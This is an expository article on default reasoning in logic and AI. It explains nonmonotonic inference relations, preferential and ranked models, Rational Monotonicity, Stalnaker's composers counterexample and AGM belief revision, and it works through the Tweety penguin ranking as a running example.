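# Representing an AI system's default conclusions as belief revision or a ranking of possible worlds

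## What are default conclusions, belief revision and a ranking of possible worlds?

A default conclusion is one that a system draws from the information it has and may have to withdraw when it learns more. In Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor's version of the standard example, from *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, someone believes that most birds fly and that penguins are birds that do not. This person learns that Tweety is a bird and infers that Tweety flies. They then learn that Tweety is a penguin. This contradicts none of the earlier information, but they must withdraw the conclusion that Tweety flies.

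In deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when any others are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Default inference is nonmonotonic because added premises can overturn a conclusion. For example, we conclude by default that a bird flies, but we conclude the opposite if we learn that the bird is a penguin.

Deduction still falls short if we write the exceptions into the rule, so that it covers only birds that are not penguins, ostriches, newly hatched, injured and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the standard objection in a discussion of laws of nature that have exceptions. Nobody can finish such a list, because many exceptions have yet to be discovered. Even with a finished list, someone who knew only that Tweety is a bird could conclude nothing from the rule until they had ruled out every exception,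 and a default is meant to give an answer before then.

Besides a set of truths, a system that reasons by default needs a way to decide what to conclude from each possible piece of information, including information that undermines its earlier conclusions. Logicians and philosophers have described this as a relation between premises and default conclusions, as a policy for revising beliefs, and as a ranking of possible worlds by plausibility. Theorems from the late 1980s and early 1990s show that the three descriptions are equivalent under stated conditions. Whether a given AI system meets those conditions is an empirical question.

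### The basic notions

The expression φ |~ ψ means that a system, given φ and nothing more, concludes ψ. All the pairs (φ, ψ) for which this holds make up the system's default inference relation. Kraus and colleagues read φ |~ ψ as "if φ, normally ψ", while Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, prefer "from φ sensibly conclude ψ". Because each conclusion is drawn from the stated premise alone, "bird |~ flies" and "bird and penguin |~ does not fly" can both hold without contradiction. A system can also conclude neither ψ nor its negation.

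In this literature, a possible world is one row of a truth table, that is, a complete assignment of true or false to every basic sentence under consideration. With three basic sentences there are eight worlds, and each additional sentence doubles the number.

A belief set is the set of sentences a system accepts, closed under logical consequence, so that whatever follows from its members is also a member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls this closure an unrealistic idealization, since no reasoner works out every consequence of what it accepts. Revision means accepting a new sentence and giving up as many old ones as necessary to keep the belief set consistent. If the new sentence is consistent with the old beliefs, the system can keep them all. If it contradicts them, the system must give up some of them, but logic generally doesn't determine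 which.

A ranking orders possible worlds from most to least plausible. Any two worlds can be compared, and ties are allowed. A ranking function assigns a number to each level, with 0 for the most plausible worlds. *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (Komo and Beierle, 2020) describes this number as a degree of surprise, so a higher number means it would be more surprising to find oneself in that world.

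To draw default conclusions from information φ using a ranking, we discard every world in which φ is false and keep the lowest-ranked worlds that remain. The default conclusions are the statements that are true in all of these worlds.

### The penguin ranking

Let the three basic sentences be "Tweety is a penguin", "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety flies". Komo and Beierle give the following ranks to the eight worlds. The last column, added here, describes what sort of thing Tweety would be in each.

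| Penguin | Bird | Flies | Rank | Tweety would be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | a sparrow |
| no | no | yes | 0 | a bat |
| no | no | no | 0 | a stone |
| no | yes | no | 1 | an ostrich |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | an ordinary penguin |
| yes | yes | yes | 2 | a flying penguin |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | a flying penguin that is not a bird |
| yes | no | no | 2 | a flightless penguin that is not a bird |

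A procedure called System Z computes these ranks from a short list of rules such as "birds usually fly" and "penguins usually do not fly".

Suppose the system learns that Tweety is a bird. Four worlds remain: the sparrow at rank 0, the ostrich and the ordinary penguin at rank 1, and the flying penguin at rank 2. The sparrow world is the only one at the lowest rank, so the system concludes by default that Tweety flies and is not a penguin. People draw the second conclusion without noticing it.

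Suppose the system learns that Tweety is a penguin. The four penguin worlds have ranks 1, 2, 2 and 2, and the one at rank 1 is the ordinary penguin, so the system concludes that Tweety is a bird and does not fly. Also learning that Tweety is a bird does not change these conclusions, because the ordinary penguin is still the lowest-ranked world left.

The same test can be put in numbers. Give any sentence the rank of the lowest world in which it is true, and write κ for the function that assigns these ranks. Then, for any φ that is true in at least one world, φ |~ ψ holds exactly when

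κ(φ and ψ) < κ(φ and not ψ).

For birds, κ(bird and flies) is 0 and κ(bird and does not fly) is 1, so the inequality holds. For penguins, κ(penguin and does not fly) is 1 and κ(penguin and flies) is 2.

When the worlds tied as most plausible disagree on a question, the system leaves it open. For example, if the system is told that Tweety is a bird that does not fly, two worlds remain, both at rank 1. Tweety is an ostrich in one and an ordinary penguin in the other, so the system draws no conclusion about whether Tweety is a penguin.

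The ranking also determines what the system believes before it learns anything. It accepts the sentences true in all three rank-0 worlds, so it believes that Tweety is not a penguin and that if Tweety is a bird, then Tweety flies. *Descriptor Revision for Conditionals* (Sauerwald, Haldimann and colleagues, 2020) derives this same belief set for a nearly identical ranking. Learning "penguin" contradicts this belief set. Revision then moves the system to the lowest-ranked penguin world, where the new belief set contains "penguin", "bird" and "does not fly", and no longer contains the belief that Tweety flies if it is a bird. The order among the worlds above rank 0 affects the system's beliefs only after it learns that Tweety is a penguin, when it determines which world the system moves to.

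This is also why a belief set alone cannot represent a system's defaults. Kraus and colleagues distinguish "if φ, normally ψ" from "normally, if φ is true then ψ is true", using the example of a flying penguin. In ordinary truth-functional logic, an "if ... then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false. Tweety is not a penguin in any rank-0 world, so the initial belief set contains both "if Tweety is a penguin, it flies" and "if Tweety is a penguin, it does not fly". We cannot tell from these sentences what the system would conclude if it learned that Tweety is a penguin. The ranking shows that it would conclude that Tweety does not fly.

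The table reflects two choices. First, it keeps the worlds in which a penguin is not a bird. Kraus and colleagues allow a modeller to delete such worlds, which turns "penguins are birds" into a hard constraint that no information can overturn. Here it is only a default. Second, the table gives the three worlds at the bottom the same rank. Sauerwald and colleagues put the world with a flying penguin that is not a bird at rank 4 and leave the other seven ranks unchanged. Both rankings support the defaults that birds fly, that penguins do not, and that penguins are birds, but they lead to different results for a penguin that is not a bird. With Sauerwald and colleagues' ranking, the system concludes that it does not fly, while with the table's ranking the system draws no conclusion about whether it flies.

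### Norm, description and mechanism

Three different claims about a system and a ranking are easily confused. The normative claim is that the system should reason as if it used a ranking of possible worlds. The descriptive claim is that some ranking reproduces the conclusions the system actually draws. The mechanistic claim is stronger than the descriptive one, because it holds that the system itself stores or computes a ranking and uses it to reach its conclusions.

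The descriptive claim can be true of a program even when the mechanistic claim is false, or at best strained. Eight worlds form 256 sets, so up to logical equivalence there are only 255 consistent things that anyone could tell a toy program about Tweety. A programmer could copy the answer for each from the penguin ranking and store it. The program's answers would then always fit the ranking, but its memory would hold no ordering of worlds, although one could be reconstructed from the answers. A second program might store the eight ranks but sometimes read the wrong row because of a bug. It would contain a ranking, but its answers would not always fit it. Neither program bears on whether reasoning by a ranking is a good idea.

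The founding papers do not always distinguish claims about how an agent should reason from claims about what is in its mind. Lehmann and Magidor argue that any reasonable procedure of default inference should have certain formal properties, and they prove that these are exactly the properties a ranking guarantees. Yet they introduce their models by writing that the agent has an ordering of states "in his mind", which sounds like a psychological claim. Kraus and colleagues were more guarded in the earlier paper, where they treat such models as only "a technical tool" for studying systems of rules. The guarded reading is safer because many different machines could produce the same pattern of conclusions, so a proof that some ranking reproduces the pattern does not show how a particular machine produces it.

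Wolfgang Spohn, the German philosopher who devised ranking functions, draws a related distinction between his own work and John Pollock's. Pollock gave computable rules for how an ideal reasoner forms beliefs from what it perceives and remembers. Spohn calls that theory entirely computational and places ranking theory at a "regulative level", meaning that it specifies what beliefs should be like but not how a mind arrives at them. He also complains that Pollock's rules lack a normative standard, a complaint that assumes a procedure is different from its justification.

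Ranking theory is an account of how beliefs ought to change, and experiments are needed to find out whether beliefs actually change that way. *Ranking Theory and Conditional Reasoning*, published in *Cognitive Science*, uses the theory to derive numerical predictions about how people handle "if ... then" inferences. According to its abstract, AI researchers had long since taken up the theory, while experimental psychologists had not. Wide use of a formalism in AI is not evidence that any particular mind or machine reasons by it.

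For AI systems, it is natural to start with the descriptive claim, which requires a notion of conclusion that an observer can check. A system's conclusion is what it answers or acts on when given the information. A system that learns that Tweety is a bird and answers "yes" to "Does Tweety fly?" has concluded that Tweety flies. So has a system that responds by ordering a net to cover the enclosure. This definition avoids disputes about whether the system has beliefs in a richer sense. It also separates drawing a conclusion from stating a rule, since a system may say that birds normally fly and still, on learning that Tweety is a bird, decline to say that Tweety flies.

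A system's answers don't fully fit the definition of a belief set, because they are finite and often inconsistent, while a belief set contains all its logical consequences and is normally consistent. The philosopher Isaac Levi dealt with the corresponding gap in people by treating a belief set as what someone is committed to believing, which may be far more than the person actually believes. This approach works for the normative claim about what a system should conclude, but not for the descriptive claim about what it does conclude. If a system answers that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, and then answers that Tweety flies, no ranking reproduces its answers, even though its commitments may be clear.

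### Origins

Aristotle discussed generalizations that hold only "for the most part". In AI the need for them became pressing in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to formalize the effects of actions and had to presume that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Several nonmonotonic logics followed, among them McCarthy's circumscription and Raymond Reiter's default logic of 1980. Yoav Shoham later proposed a general account of these logics in terms of preferred, or most normal, worlds. Belief revision took its standard form in a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give the AGM theory its name. Alchourrón and Makinson had been working on changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors on conditional sentences. Ranking functions are slightly older. Spohn points out that his rules for changing them date from 1983 and entail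 the standard AGM axioms. In 1991 Makinson and Gärdenfors connected belief revision with nonmonotonic logic by reading φ |~ ψ to mean that ψ belongs to the belief set after revision by φ.

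## Which patterns of default inference can a ranking of worlds produce?

Any ranking of worlds yields a default inference relation, but not every relation comes from a ranking. For example, a system could conclude that Tweety flies when told "Tweety is a bird and has wings", but that Tweety does not fly when told "Tweety has wings and is a bird". No ranking produces those answers, because both sentences are true in the same worlds. Kraus and colleagues stated six rules that a well-behaved relation should obey. A relation can obey all six without coming from a ranking, but Lehmann and Magidor proved that it does come from one if it also obeys a further rule, Rational Monotonicity.

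### The six rules

Here φ, ψ and χ stand for any sentences. The examples use the penguin ranking, except the last, which is Kraus and colleagues' own.

- Reflexivity: φ |~ φ. Told that Tweety is a bird, the system concludes that Tweety is a bird.
- Left Logical Equivalence: if φ and ψ are logically equivalent and φ |~ χ, then ψ |~ χ. "Bird and penguin" leads to the same conclusions as "penguin and bird".
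- Right Weakening: if φ |~ ψ and ψ logically implies χ, then φ |~ χ. A system that concludes "Tweety flies and is not a penguin" also concludes "Tweety flies".
- Cut: if (φ and ψ) |~ χ and φ |~ ψ, then φ |~ χ. Penguins that are birds normally don't fly, and penguins are normally birds, so penguins normally don't fly.
- Cautious Monotonicity: if φ |~ ψ and φ |~ χ, then (φ and ψ) |~ χ. Penguins are normally birds and normally don't fly, so penguins that are birds normally don't fly.
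- Or: if φ |~ χ and ψ |~ χ, then (φ or ψ) |~ χ. If the party is normally great when John comes and normally great when Cathy comes, it is normally great when at least one of them comes.

Cut and Cautious Monotonicity together mean that if the system learns something it had already concluded, its conclusions stay the same. Both rules are open to dispute. Cut treats a default conclusion as being as secure as the information behind it, but one might think that confidence falls with each step in a chain of defaults. Cautious Monotonicity is a modest rule, but David Makinson showed that it fails in Reiter's default logic, an established formalism.

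The rule And lets a system combine its conclusions: if φ |~ ψ and φ |~ χ, then φ |~ (ψ and χ). It follows from the other rules. Cautious Monotonicity gives (φ and ψ) |~ χ. Reflexivity and Right Weakening give (φ and ψ and χ) |~ (ψ and χ). Applying Cut twice removes χ and then ψ from the left side, which leaves φ |~ (ψ and χ). A system that accepts every statement that is at least 90 per cent probable can violate And, because two statements may each be that probable while their conjunction is not.

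Transitivity and contraposition, two familiar patterns of deductive logic, are not on the list because both fail in the penguin ranking. Transitivity would let us infer "penguins fly" from "penguins are birds" and "birds fly". Contraposition would let us infer "penguins are normally not birds" from "birds are normally not penguins". Kraus and colleagues prove that adding either pattern to their rules brings back full monotonicity.

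The Or rule is the most open to objection when we apply it to an actual system. Kraus and colleagues concede that it fails if φ |~ ψ means "if all I know is φ, it is sensible to suppose ψ". An observer who gives a system only φ is testing something close to this. Suppose I know that a stranger has an even number of coins in their pocket. I would conclude that someone counted them, as I would if I knew that the number was odd. But I always know that the number is even or odd, and that gives me no reason to think anyone counted.

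They reply that the premise implicitly refers to knowledge. The conclusion rests on "I know that the number is even", and once we write this out, Or allows only the harmless inference from "I know that it is even or I know that it is odd". This seems right to me as logic, but it means that anyone studying a system needs worlds that describe what the system knows or has heard, as well as coins or birds. Kraus and colleagues have a weaker kind of model for relations that obey the other five rules but not Or, in which each state has a set of worlds that the reasoner considers possible.

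### Rational Monotonicity

Even Cautious Monotonicity protects a conclusion only when the system learns something it already expected. Rational Monotonicity extends the protection to anything the system did not expect to be false:

if φ |~ ψ, and φ |~ not χ does not hold, then (φ and χ) |~ ψ.

Before learning anything, the system with the penguin ranking believes that Tweety is not a penguin and has no opinion on whether Tweety is a bird. When it learns that Tweety is a bird, the rule requires it to keep believing that Tweety is not a penguin, and it does. Kraus and colleagues argue for the rule with another party example. They say that if we expect the party to be great, but do not expect it to be great if Peter comes, we should also expect Peter to stay away.

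Unlike the other six rules, which derive a conclusion only from other conclusions, Rational Monotonicity also depends on a conclusion the system does not draw. An observer who has only a list of the system's conclusions therefore can't apply the rule without knowing that the list is complete.

A policy for forming beliefs can satisfy Rational Monotonicity without starting from a ranking of worlds. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) studies one that derives beliefs from probabilities by accepting the strongest proposition whose probability is stable.

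### Partial orders and labelled states

A relation that obeys the six rules but breaks Rational Monotonicity needs a looser structure than a ranking. Kraus and colleagues use a preferential model, which has a set of states, a label that assigns one world to each state, and a strict partial order on the states. In a partial order, two states can be incomparable, meaning that neither is more plausible and they are not tied. A φ-state is a state in which φ is true, and it is minimal if no other φ-state is below it. The model yields φ |~ ψ when ψ is true in every minimal φ-state. The order must also satisfy smoothness, which requires every φ-state to be minimal or to have a minimal φ-state below it. This always holds when there are finitely many states.

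McCarthy's circumscription gives a natural example of incomparable worlds. Suppose objects are normally not special, and the method can compare two worlds only if they agree on whether a given object is beautiful. With no other information, the system concludes that the object isn't special. If it then learns that the object is either both beautiful and special or neither, the two remaining worlds disagree about beauty. The method can't compare them, so the system drops its conclusion. It also drops the conclusion if it learns instead that the object is exactly one of the two. The system would therefore give up its conclusion whichever of these facts it learned, even though one of them must be true. No ranking allows this, because Rational Monotonicity rules it out.

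Shoham ordered the worlds themselves, which is simpler, but the labels are needed because some relations that obey all six rules have no model of that kind. For example, suppose that exactly one of Ann, Bob and Carl committed a theft. A detective told only this concludes that it wasn't Carl. If told that it was Ann or Carl, the detective leaves both possibilities open, and does the same if told that it was Bob or Carl.

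No ordering of the three worlds produces these answers. If the detective excludes Carl when all three are suspects, the ordering must place Ann's world or Bob's world below Carl's. If Ann's is below, the detective should also exclude Carl when told that it was Ann or Carl. If Bob's is below, the detective should also exclude Carl when told that it was Bob or Carl.

Two states labelled with Carl's world solve the problem, one above Ann's state and the other above Bob's. When all three are suspects, each Carl state has a more plausible state below it, so the detective excludes Carl. When Bob is no longer a suspect, nothing remains below the second Carl state, so the detective no longer excludes Carl. The two states can represent two ways Carl might have done it that the language of the case doesn't distinguish. The example has the same structure as a four-state model that Kraus and colleagues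 set as an exercise.

### The two representation theorems

Kraus and colleagues call a relation preferential if it obeys the six rules. They proved that a relation is preferential if and only if some preferential model yields it. Ernest Adams had earlier studied the same system of rules as a logic of highly probable conditionals.

Lehmann and Magidor call a preferential relation rational if it also satisfies Rational Monotonicity. A ranked model is a preferential model that assigns each state a level, with one state more plausible than another exactly when its level is lower. Their theorem is that a relation is rational if and only if some ranked model yields it. If the language has finitely many basic sentences, a finite model suffices in both theorems.

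A finite ranked model needs only one state for each world. If two states carry the same world, the higher one is never minimal, because every sentence true in it is also true in the lower one. Deleting the higher state leaves a ranking of worlds. Some worlds may be missing from the ranking. If "penguins are birds" is a hard constraint, for example, the worlds where penguins are not birds are missing, and the system would conclude a contradiction if told that one of them was actual. Kraus and colleagues suggest that most people would treat "I am the Queen of England" this way.

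The easy half of each theorem is checking that the models obey the rules. For Or, suppose χ is true in every minimal φ-state and every minimal ψ-state, and take a minimal state for "φ or ψ". At least one of φ and ψ is true there, and the state is also minimal for that sentence, so χ is true there. For Cautious Monotonicity, suppose ψ and χ are true in every minimal φ-state, and take a minimal state s for "φ and ψ". If s were not a minimal φ-state, then by smoothness there would be a minimal φ-state below it. ψ would be true in that lower state, so s would not be minimal for "φ and ψ". Hence s is a minimal φ-state, and χ is true in it.

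Rational Monotonicity depends on the states being ranked in levels. If φ |~ not χ fails, then χ is true in some φ-state on the lowest level that contains φ-states. The minimal states for "φ and χ" are therefore on that level too. They are also minimal φ-states, so everything the system concluded from φ is still true in them.

The harder half of the proof builds a model from an inference relation. A world is normal for φ if everything the system concludes from φ is true in it. The rules guarantee that φ |~ ψ holds exactly when ψ is true in all the normal worlds for φ. Suppose the system does not conclude ψ from φ. If ψ were true in every normal world for φ, a finite number of the system's conclusions from φ would together imply ψ. The And rule would combine those conclusions into one, and Right Weakening would then give φ |~ ψ, contrary to the assumption.

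Kraus and colleagues define a state (m, φ) for each sentence φ and each world m that is normal for φ, so a world that is normal for several sentences labels several states. They call φ at least as ordinary as ψ if (φ or ψ) |~ φ, and they place (m, φ) below (n, ψ) if φ is at least as ordinary as ψ and ψ is false in m. They then show that the worlds labelling the minimal φ-states are exactly the normal worlds for φ, so the model produces the inference relation they started from.

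Lehmann and Magidor keep the pairs but change the comparison. They count φ as at least as plausible as ψ if a system told "φ or ψ" does not conclude that φ is false. Any two sentences the system treats as possible are comparable, because concluding from "φ or ψ" that both are false would be a contradiction. Rational Monotonicity makes the comparison transitive. The sentences therefore fall into levels, and each state takes the level of the sentence in its pair.

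### Three worlds that break the rule

The smallest example of the difference between the two kinds of model has three worlds. Let x be more plausible than y, and let z be comparable to neither. Let ψ be true at x and z, and χ at y and z. Lehmann and Magidor credit this example to Makinson. For instance, suppose Tweety is a bird in all three worlds, ψ is "Tweety flies" and χ is "Tweety is green".

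| World | Tweety flies (ψ) | Tweety is green (χ) | Worlds more plausible than it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | yes | no | none |
| y | no | yes | x |
| z | yes | yes | none |

Let φ be the information that one of these worlds is actual. The minimal worlds are x and z. Tweety flies in both, so the system concludes that Tweety flies (φ |~ ψ). Tweety is green in z, so the system does not conclude that Tweety isn't green. Learning that Tweety is green rules out x, the only world more plausible than y, so y and z are now minimal. Tweety doesn't fly in y, so the system no longer concludes that Tweety flies. This violates Rational Monotonicity, which forbids withdrawing a conclusion on learning something the system had not concluded was false.

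A ranking must place z below y, level with it, or above it. If z is below y, then z is the only minimal world once the system learns that Tweety is green, and the system still concludes that Tweety flies. If z is level with y or above it, then z is also above x, so the system starts out concluding that Tweety isn't green, and the rule doesn't apply. A ranking can't tie z with both x and y, because x and y would then be tied with each other, and x is below y.

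Lehmann and Magidor also use the example to separate Rational Monotonicity from a weaker principle, Disjunctive Rationality. Disjunctive Rationality requires a system that draws a conclusion from "φ or ψ" to draw the same conclusion from at least one of φ and ψ. The detective violates it by concluding "not Carl" from "Ann, Bob or Carl" but from neither "Ann or Carl" nor "Bob or Carl". Any violation requires at least four states, so the three-world system satisfies the principle.

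### Verdi, Bizet and Satie

Violating Rational Monotonicity looks like a clear mistake in the green bird example, but the philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave an example in which a violation looks reasonable. It comes from his paper on what a nonmonotonic consequence relation is, and Strasser and Antonelli (2024) set it out as follows in *Robert Stalnaker’s Counter-Example to Rational Monotony*.

Someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. They learn that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots. Verdi might be French or Bizet might be Italian, so they suspend judgment about both. Nothing they have learned concerns Satie, so they still conclude that Satie is French. They also stop rejecting the idea that Verdi and Satie were compatriots, because Verdi might be French. If they then learn that Verdi and Satie were compatriots too, all three composers must share a nationality,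 which could be French or Italian. Stalnaker holds that they should no longer conclude that Satie is French, even though they did not expect the new information to be false.

These verdicts fit the three-world example exactly. We assume that each composer is either French or Italian, and we call one world more plausible than another if the original beliefs it gives up are only some of those the other gives up.

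| World | Verdi | Bizet | Satie | Original beliefs given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | Italian | Italian | French | the one about Bizet |
| y | Italian | Italian | Italian | those about Bizet and Satie |
| z | French | French | French | the one about Verdi |

World x is more plausible than y, and z is not comparable to either. World z is more plausible than a fourth world, in which Verdi and Bizet were both French and Satie was Italian. "Satie is French" is true at x and z, and "Verdi and Satie were compatriots" is true at y and z.

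A defender of the rule can question whether z and y are incomparable. World y requires two mistakes and z only one. If each mistake is equally surprising and they are independent, z is more plausible, and the person should still conclude that Satie is French after learning that all three were compatriots. If instead the person is so much surer about Verdi that one mistake about him is at least as surprising as two about the others, then z is less plausible than x from the start. On first learning that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, the person should then conclude that Bizet is Italian and continue to reject that Verdi and Satie were compatriots. In that case, Rational Monotonicity would not apply to the second piece of news.

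So anyone who shares all of Stalnaker's verdicts must decline to compare one mistake about Verdi with two about the others. I don't find that irrational. A person may have no view about which is more surprising, which is different from judging them equal. They might also be undecided between two rankings, one with z below x and one with z above y, and accept only what follows from both. "Satie is French" still follows from both rankings after the first piece of news, but only from the ranking with z below x after the second, so this person reproduces Stalnaker's verdicts. Lehmann and Magidor note that, in general, the conclusions common to several rational relations may not form a rational relation.

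The rule can also be defended by considering how the person learned the two facts. According to *When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013), Stalnaker himself said that many supposed counterexamples to the AGM postulates for belief revision disappear once the model includes how the agent came by the new information. In the composers' case, a friend who says that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, and then adds Satie, may seem to be listing Italian composers. That would be a reason to take y more seriously, but it comes from the friend's remarks, not from the facts about nationality. If the worlds also describe those remarks, the example may no longer break the rule. This defence works only if there is such information, though, and the example as stated mentions none. Someone who is free to invent it can explain away almost any violation.

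Philosophers, particularly John Pollock, have also objected to the corresponding principle for "if it were the case that ..." sentences. Lehmann and Magidor answer that those objections don't apply to default inference, because a sentence about what would have happened depends on what the actual world is like, whereas a default inference relation makes no reference to the actual world. Their answer doesn't apply to Stalnaker's composers example, which is about what to infer on learning something.

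*Stalnaker's logical problem of conditionals is unsolvable* (2026) proves that Stalnaker's own theory of conditionals satisfies a version of Rational Monotonicity. In that theory, a function selects at most one world for each supposition. If the supposition becomes narrower but the selected world still fits it, the function selects the same world again. A person who had to settle on either x or z after the first piece of news would also obey the rule, so the counterexample depends on the person leaving both possibilities open.

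### What is lost without the rule

A system that obeys only the six rules still handles penguins correctly. Suppose the stated defaults are that penguins are birds, that penguins don't fly and that birds fly. Cautious Monotonicity lets the system conclude that a penguin that is a bird doesn't fly, so the more specific default overrides the default that birds fly. It follows, with the help of Or, that birds normally have the property "if it is a penguin, it doesn't fly". Since birds normally fly, they are normally not penguins. Kraus and colleagues obtain these conclusions without comparing every pair of worlds.

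The six rules alone allow irrelevant information to block a conclusion. A system that obeys them can conclude that birds fly, have no expectation about their colour, and still not conclude that green birds fly. It could do the same for birds seen on a Tuesday, so an observer who wanted to know when the system expects a bird to fly would have to test each additional detail separately. If the system also obeys Rational Monotonicity, an observer who knows that it concludes that birds fly, and that it does not conclude that they aren't green, can infer that it expects green birds to fly.

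Some formalisms give up this guarantee to express a certain kind of exception. *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* shows this for the semi-normal defaults of Reiter's logic, which have an extra condition that the system need not believe, such as "presume that the shop is open, unless there is evidence that it is shut or that today is a holiday". With no information, the system concludes that the shop is open but does not conclude that today isn't a holiday. If it then learns that today is a holiday, it withdraws the conclusion that the shop is open, which violates Rational Monotonicity. A system with a ranking that concludes the shop is open, and withdraws this on holidays, must also presume that today isn't a holiday. That seems a minor drawback to me, since a system that sends someone to the shop is already relying on there being no holiday.

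Rational Monotonicity does not determine what a system should conclude from a list of stated defaults. Given only "birds fly", it requires that either green birds fly or birds are normally not green. Some rankings satisfy only the second condition, so "green birds fly" does not hold in every ranking that fits the list. Lehmann and Magidor prove that, for any list of defaults, the conclusions that hold in all its ranked models are exactly those that hold in all its preferential models. These conclusions already follow from the six rules. Drawing further conclusions requires choosing a particular ranking, and Lehmann and Magidor propose a method for this called rational closure.

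## Why does AGM belief revision amount to choosing the most plausible worlds?

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson started from a system that already has beliefs and asked what it may believe after it learns something new. If the system's beliefs change as their eight postulates require, there is always a plausibility ranking of possible worlds that reproduces the changes, even though the postulates don't refer to worlds or plausibility. After learning a sentence, the system believes whatever holds in all of the most plausible worlds where that sentence is true.

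### The eight postulates

Suppose a system believes the sentences a ("lamp A is on"), b ("lamp B is on") and c ("lamp C is on"). K is the system's belief set, and K ∗ φ is its belief set after it learns φ. Cn(X) is the set of logical consequences of X. The expansion K + φ, defined as Cn(K ∪ {φ}), adds φ and everything that then follows to K, and removes nothing. If φ contradicts K, then K + φ contains every sentence, because everything follows from a contradiction.

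The names below are the ones the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses in its entry on belief revision.

1. Closure: K ∗ φ = Cn(K ∗ φ). The result is again a belief set. This forbids accepting "A is on" and "if A is on, B is on" without accepting "B is on".
2. Success: φ ∈ K ∗ φ. The system accepts what it learns. This forbids ignoring or rejecting the news.
3. Inclusion: K ∗ φ ⊆ K + φ. This forbids adopting a belief that doesn't follow from the old beliefs and the news together.
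4. Vacuity: if ¬φ ∉ K, then K + φ ⊆ K ∗ φ. This forbids giving up any belief when the news is consistent with all of them.
5. Consistency: if φ is consistent, so is K ∗ φ. This forbids keeping old beliefs that contradict the news.
6. Extensionality: if φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then K ∗ φ = K ∗ ψ. This forbids reacting differently to two wordings of the same information.
7. Superexpansion: K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (K ∗ φ) + ψ. Suppose the system learns φ and ψ together. This forbids any conclusion that it could not have reached by revising by φ and then simply adding ψ.
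8. Subexpansion: if ¬ψ ∉ K ∗ φ, then (K ∗ φ) + ψ ⊆ K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ). Suppose ψ is consistent with what the system would believe after learning φ. This forbids losing any of those beliefs when it learns φ and ψ together.

The last two postulates apply the idea of Inclusion and Vacuity to the revised belief set. Together they require K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) to equal (K ∗ φ) + ψ whenever ψ is consistent with K ∗ φ. For example, suppose the system would conclude, if it learned that A and B are not both on, that exactly one of them is on, with no view about which, and that C is still on. If it instead learns in a single message that A and B are not both on and that A is on, it must conclude that A is on, B is off and C is on.

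*AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) describes the postulates as applying when the new information is correct beyond any doubt and the old beliefs may be wrong. A system that weighs a dubious message against its existing beliefs, and sometimes rejects the message, violates Success but isn't necessarily reasoning badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly calls Success the most controversial of the first six postulates.

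The postulates also do not determine which lamp the system should believe is off when it learns that A and B are not both on. *General Belief Revision*, by Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran, describes the postulates as constraints that many different revision functions satisfy.

### From spheres to rankings

We can translate the postulates into a rule about sets of worlds. Let [K] be the set of worlds in which everything in K is true, and [φ] the set of worlds in which φ is true. The first six postulates amount to requiring that revision by a consistent φ selects a non-empty set of worlds from [φ], and that if some worlds in [K] are also in [φ], it selects exactly those.

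This rule allows any selection when φ contradicts K. It also does not connect the selections for different sentences. The last two postulates connect them, which is why a single ordering can generate all the selections.

Adam Grove described that ordering in 1988 as a system of spheres, an idea he took from David Lewis's account of counterfactuals. The innermost sphere is [K], and each larger sphere adds worlds that are further from what the system believes. To revise by φ, we find the smallest sphere that contains a world where φ is true. The new beliefs are the sentences true in all the φ-worlds in that sphere. Grove proved that the revision functions defined this way are exactly those that satisfy the eight postulates.

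A system of spheres is a ranking drawn as a picture. If we number the spheres outwards from 0 and give each world the number of the smallest sphere that contains it, we get the levels of a ranking. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon made this change of format in 1991, for languages with finitely many basic sentences. They call a ranking faithful to K if its most plausible worlds are exactly the worlds in [K]. Their theorem is that a revision function satisfies the postulates if and only if each belief set K has a faithful ranking such that, for every φ,

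[K ∗ φ] = min([φ]),

where min([φ]) is the set of lowest-ranked worlds in [φ].

The theorem assigns each belief set its own ranking of worlds. It doesn't connect the ranking for K with the ranking the system uses after revising K, so it covers only one revision at a time.

### Why the theorem holds

The easier half of the proof is to start with a faithful ranking and check that it satisfies the postulates. The sentences true in every world of a set include all their own consequences, which gives Closure. The worlds in min([φ]) are φ-worlds, which gives Success. With finitely many worlds, any non-empty set of them has a lowest level, which gives Consistency. Equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, which gives Extensionality.

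Inclusion and Vacuity both hold when φ is consistent with K. In that case φ is true in some of the worlds in [K]. The worlds in [K] are the ones at the bottom of the ranking, so min([φ]) consists of exactly the worlds in both [K] and [φ]. The sentences true in all of those worlds are the sentences in K + φ. If φ contradicts K, Vacuity doesn't apply, and Inclusion holds because K + φ contains every sentence.

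The last two postulates hold for the same reason that Rational Monotonicity holds in a ranked model. The worlds in min([φ]) where ψ is true, if there are any, are the lowest worlds where φ and ψ are both true.

The harder half of the proof is constructing a ranking from a revision function that satisfies the postulates. Katsuno and Mendelzon compare two worlds, w and v, by telling the system that one of them is actual. With finitely many basic sentences, there is a sentence true in exactly w and v. They revise K by that sentence and count w as at least as plausible as v if the system still considers w possible afterward.

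Success and Consistency guarantee that at least one of the two worlds remains, so any two worlds are comparable. If w is in [K] and v isn't, then Inclusion and Vacuity leave only w, so w is strictly more plausible. If both are in [K], both remain and are tied. The comparison is therefore faithful to K.

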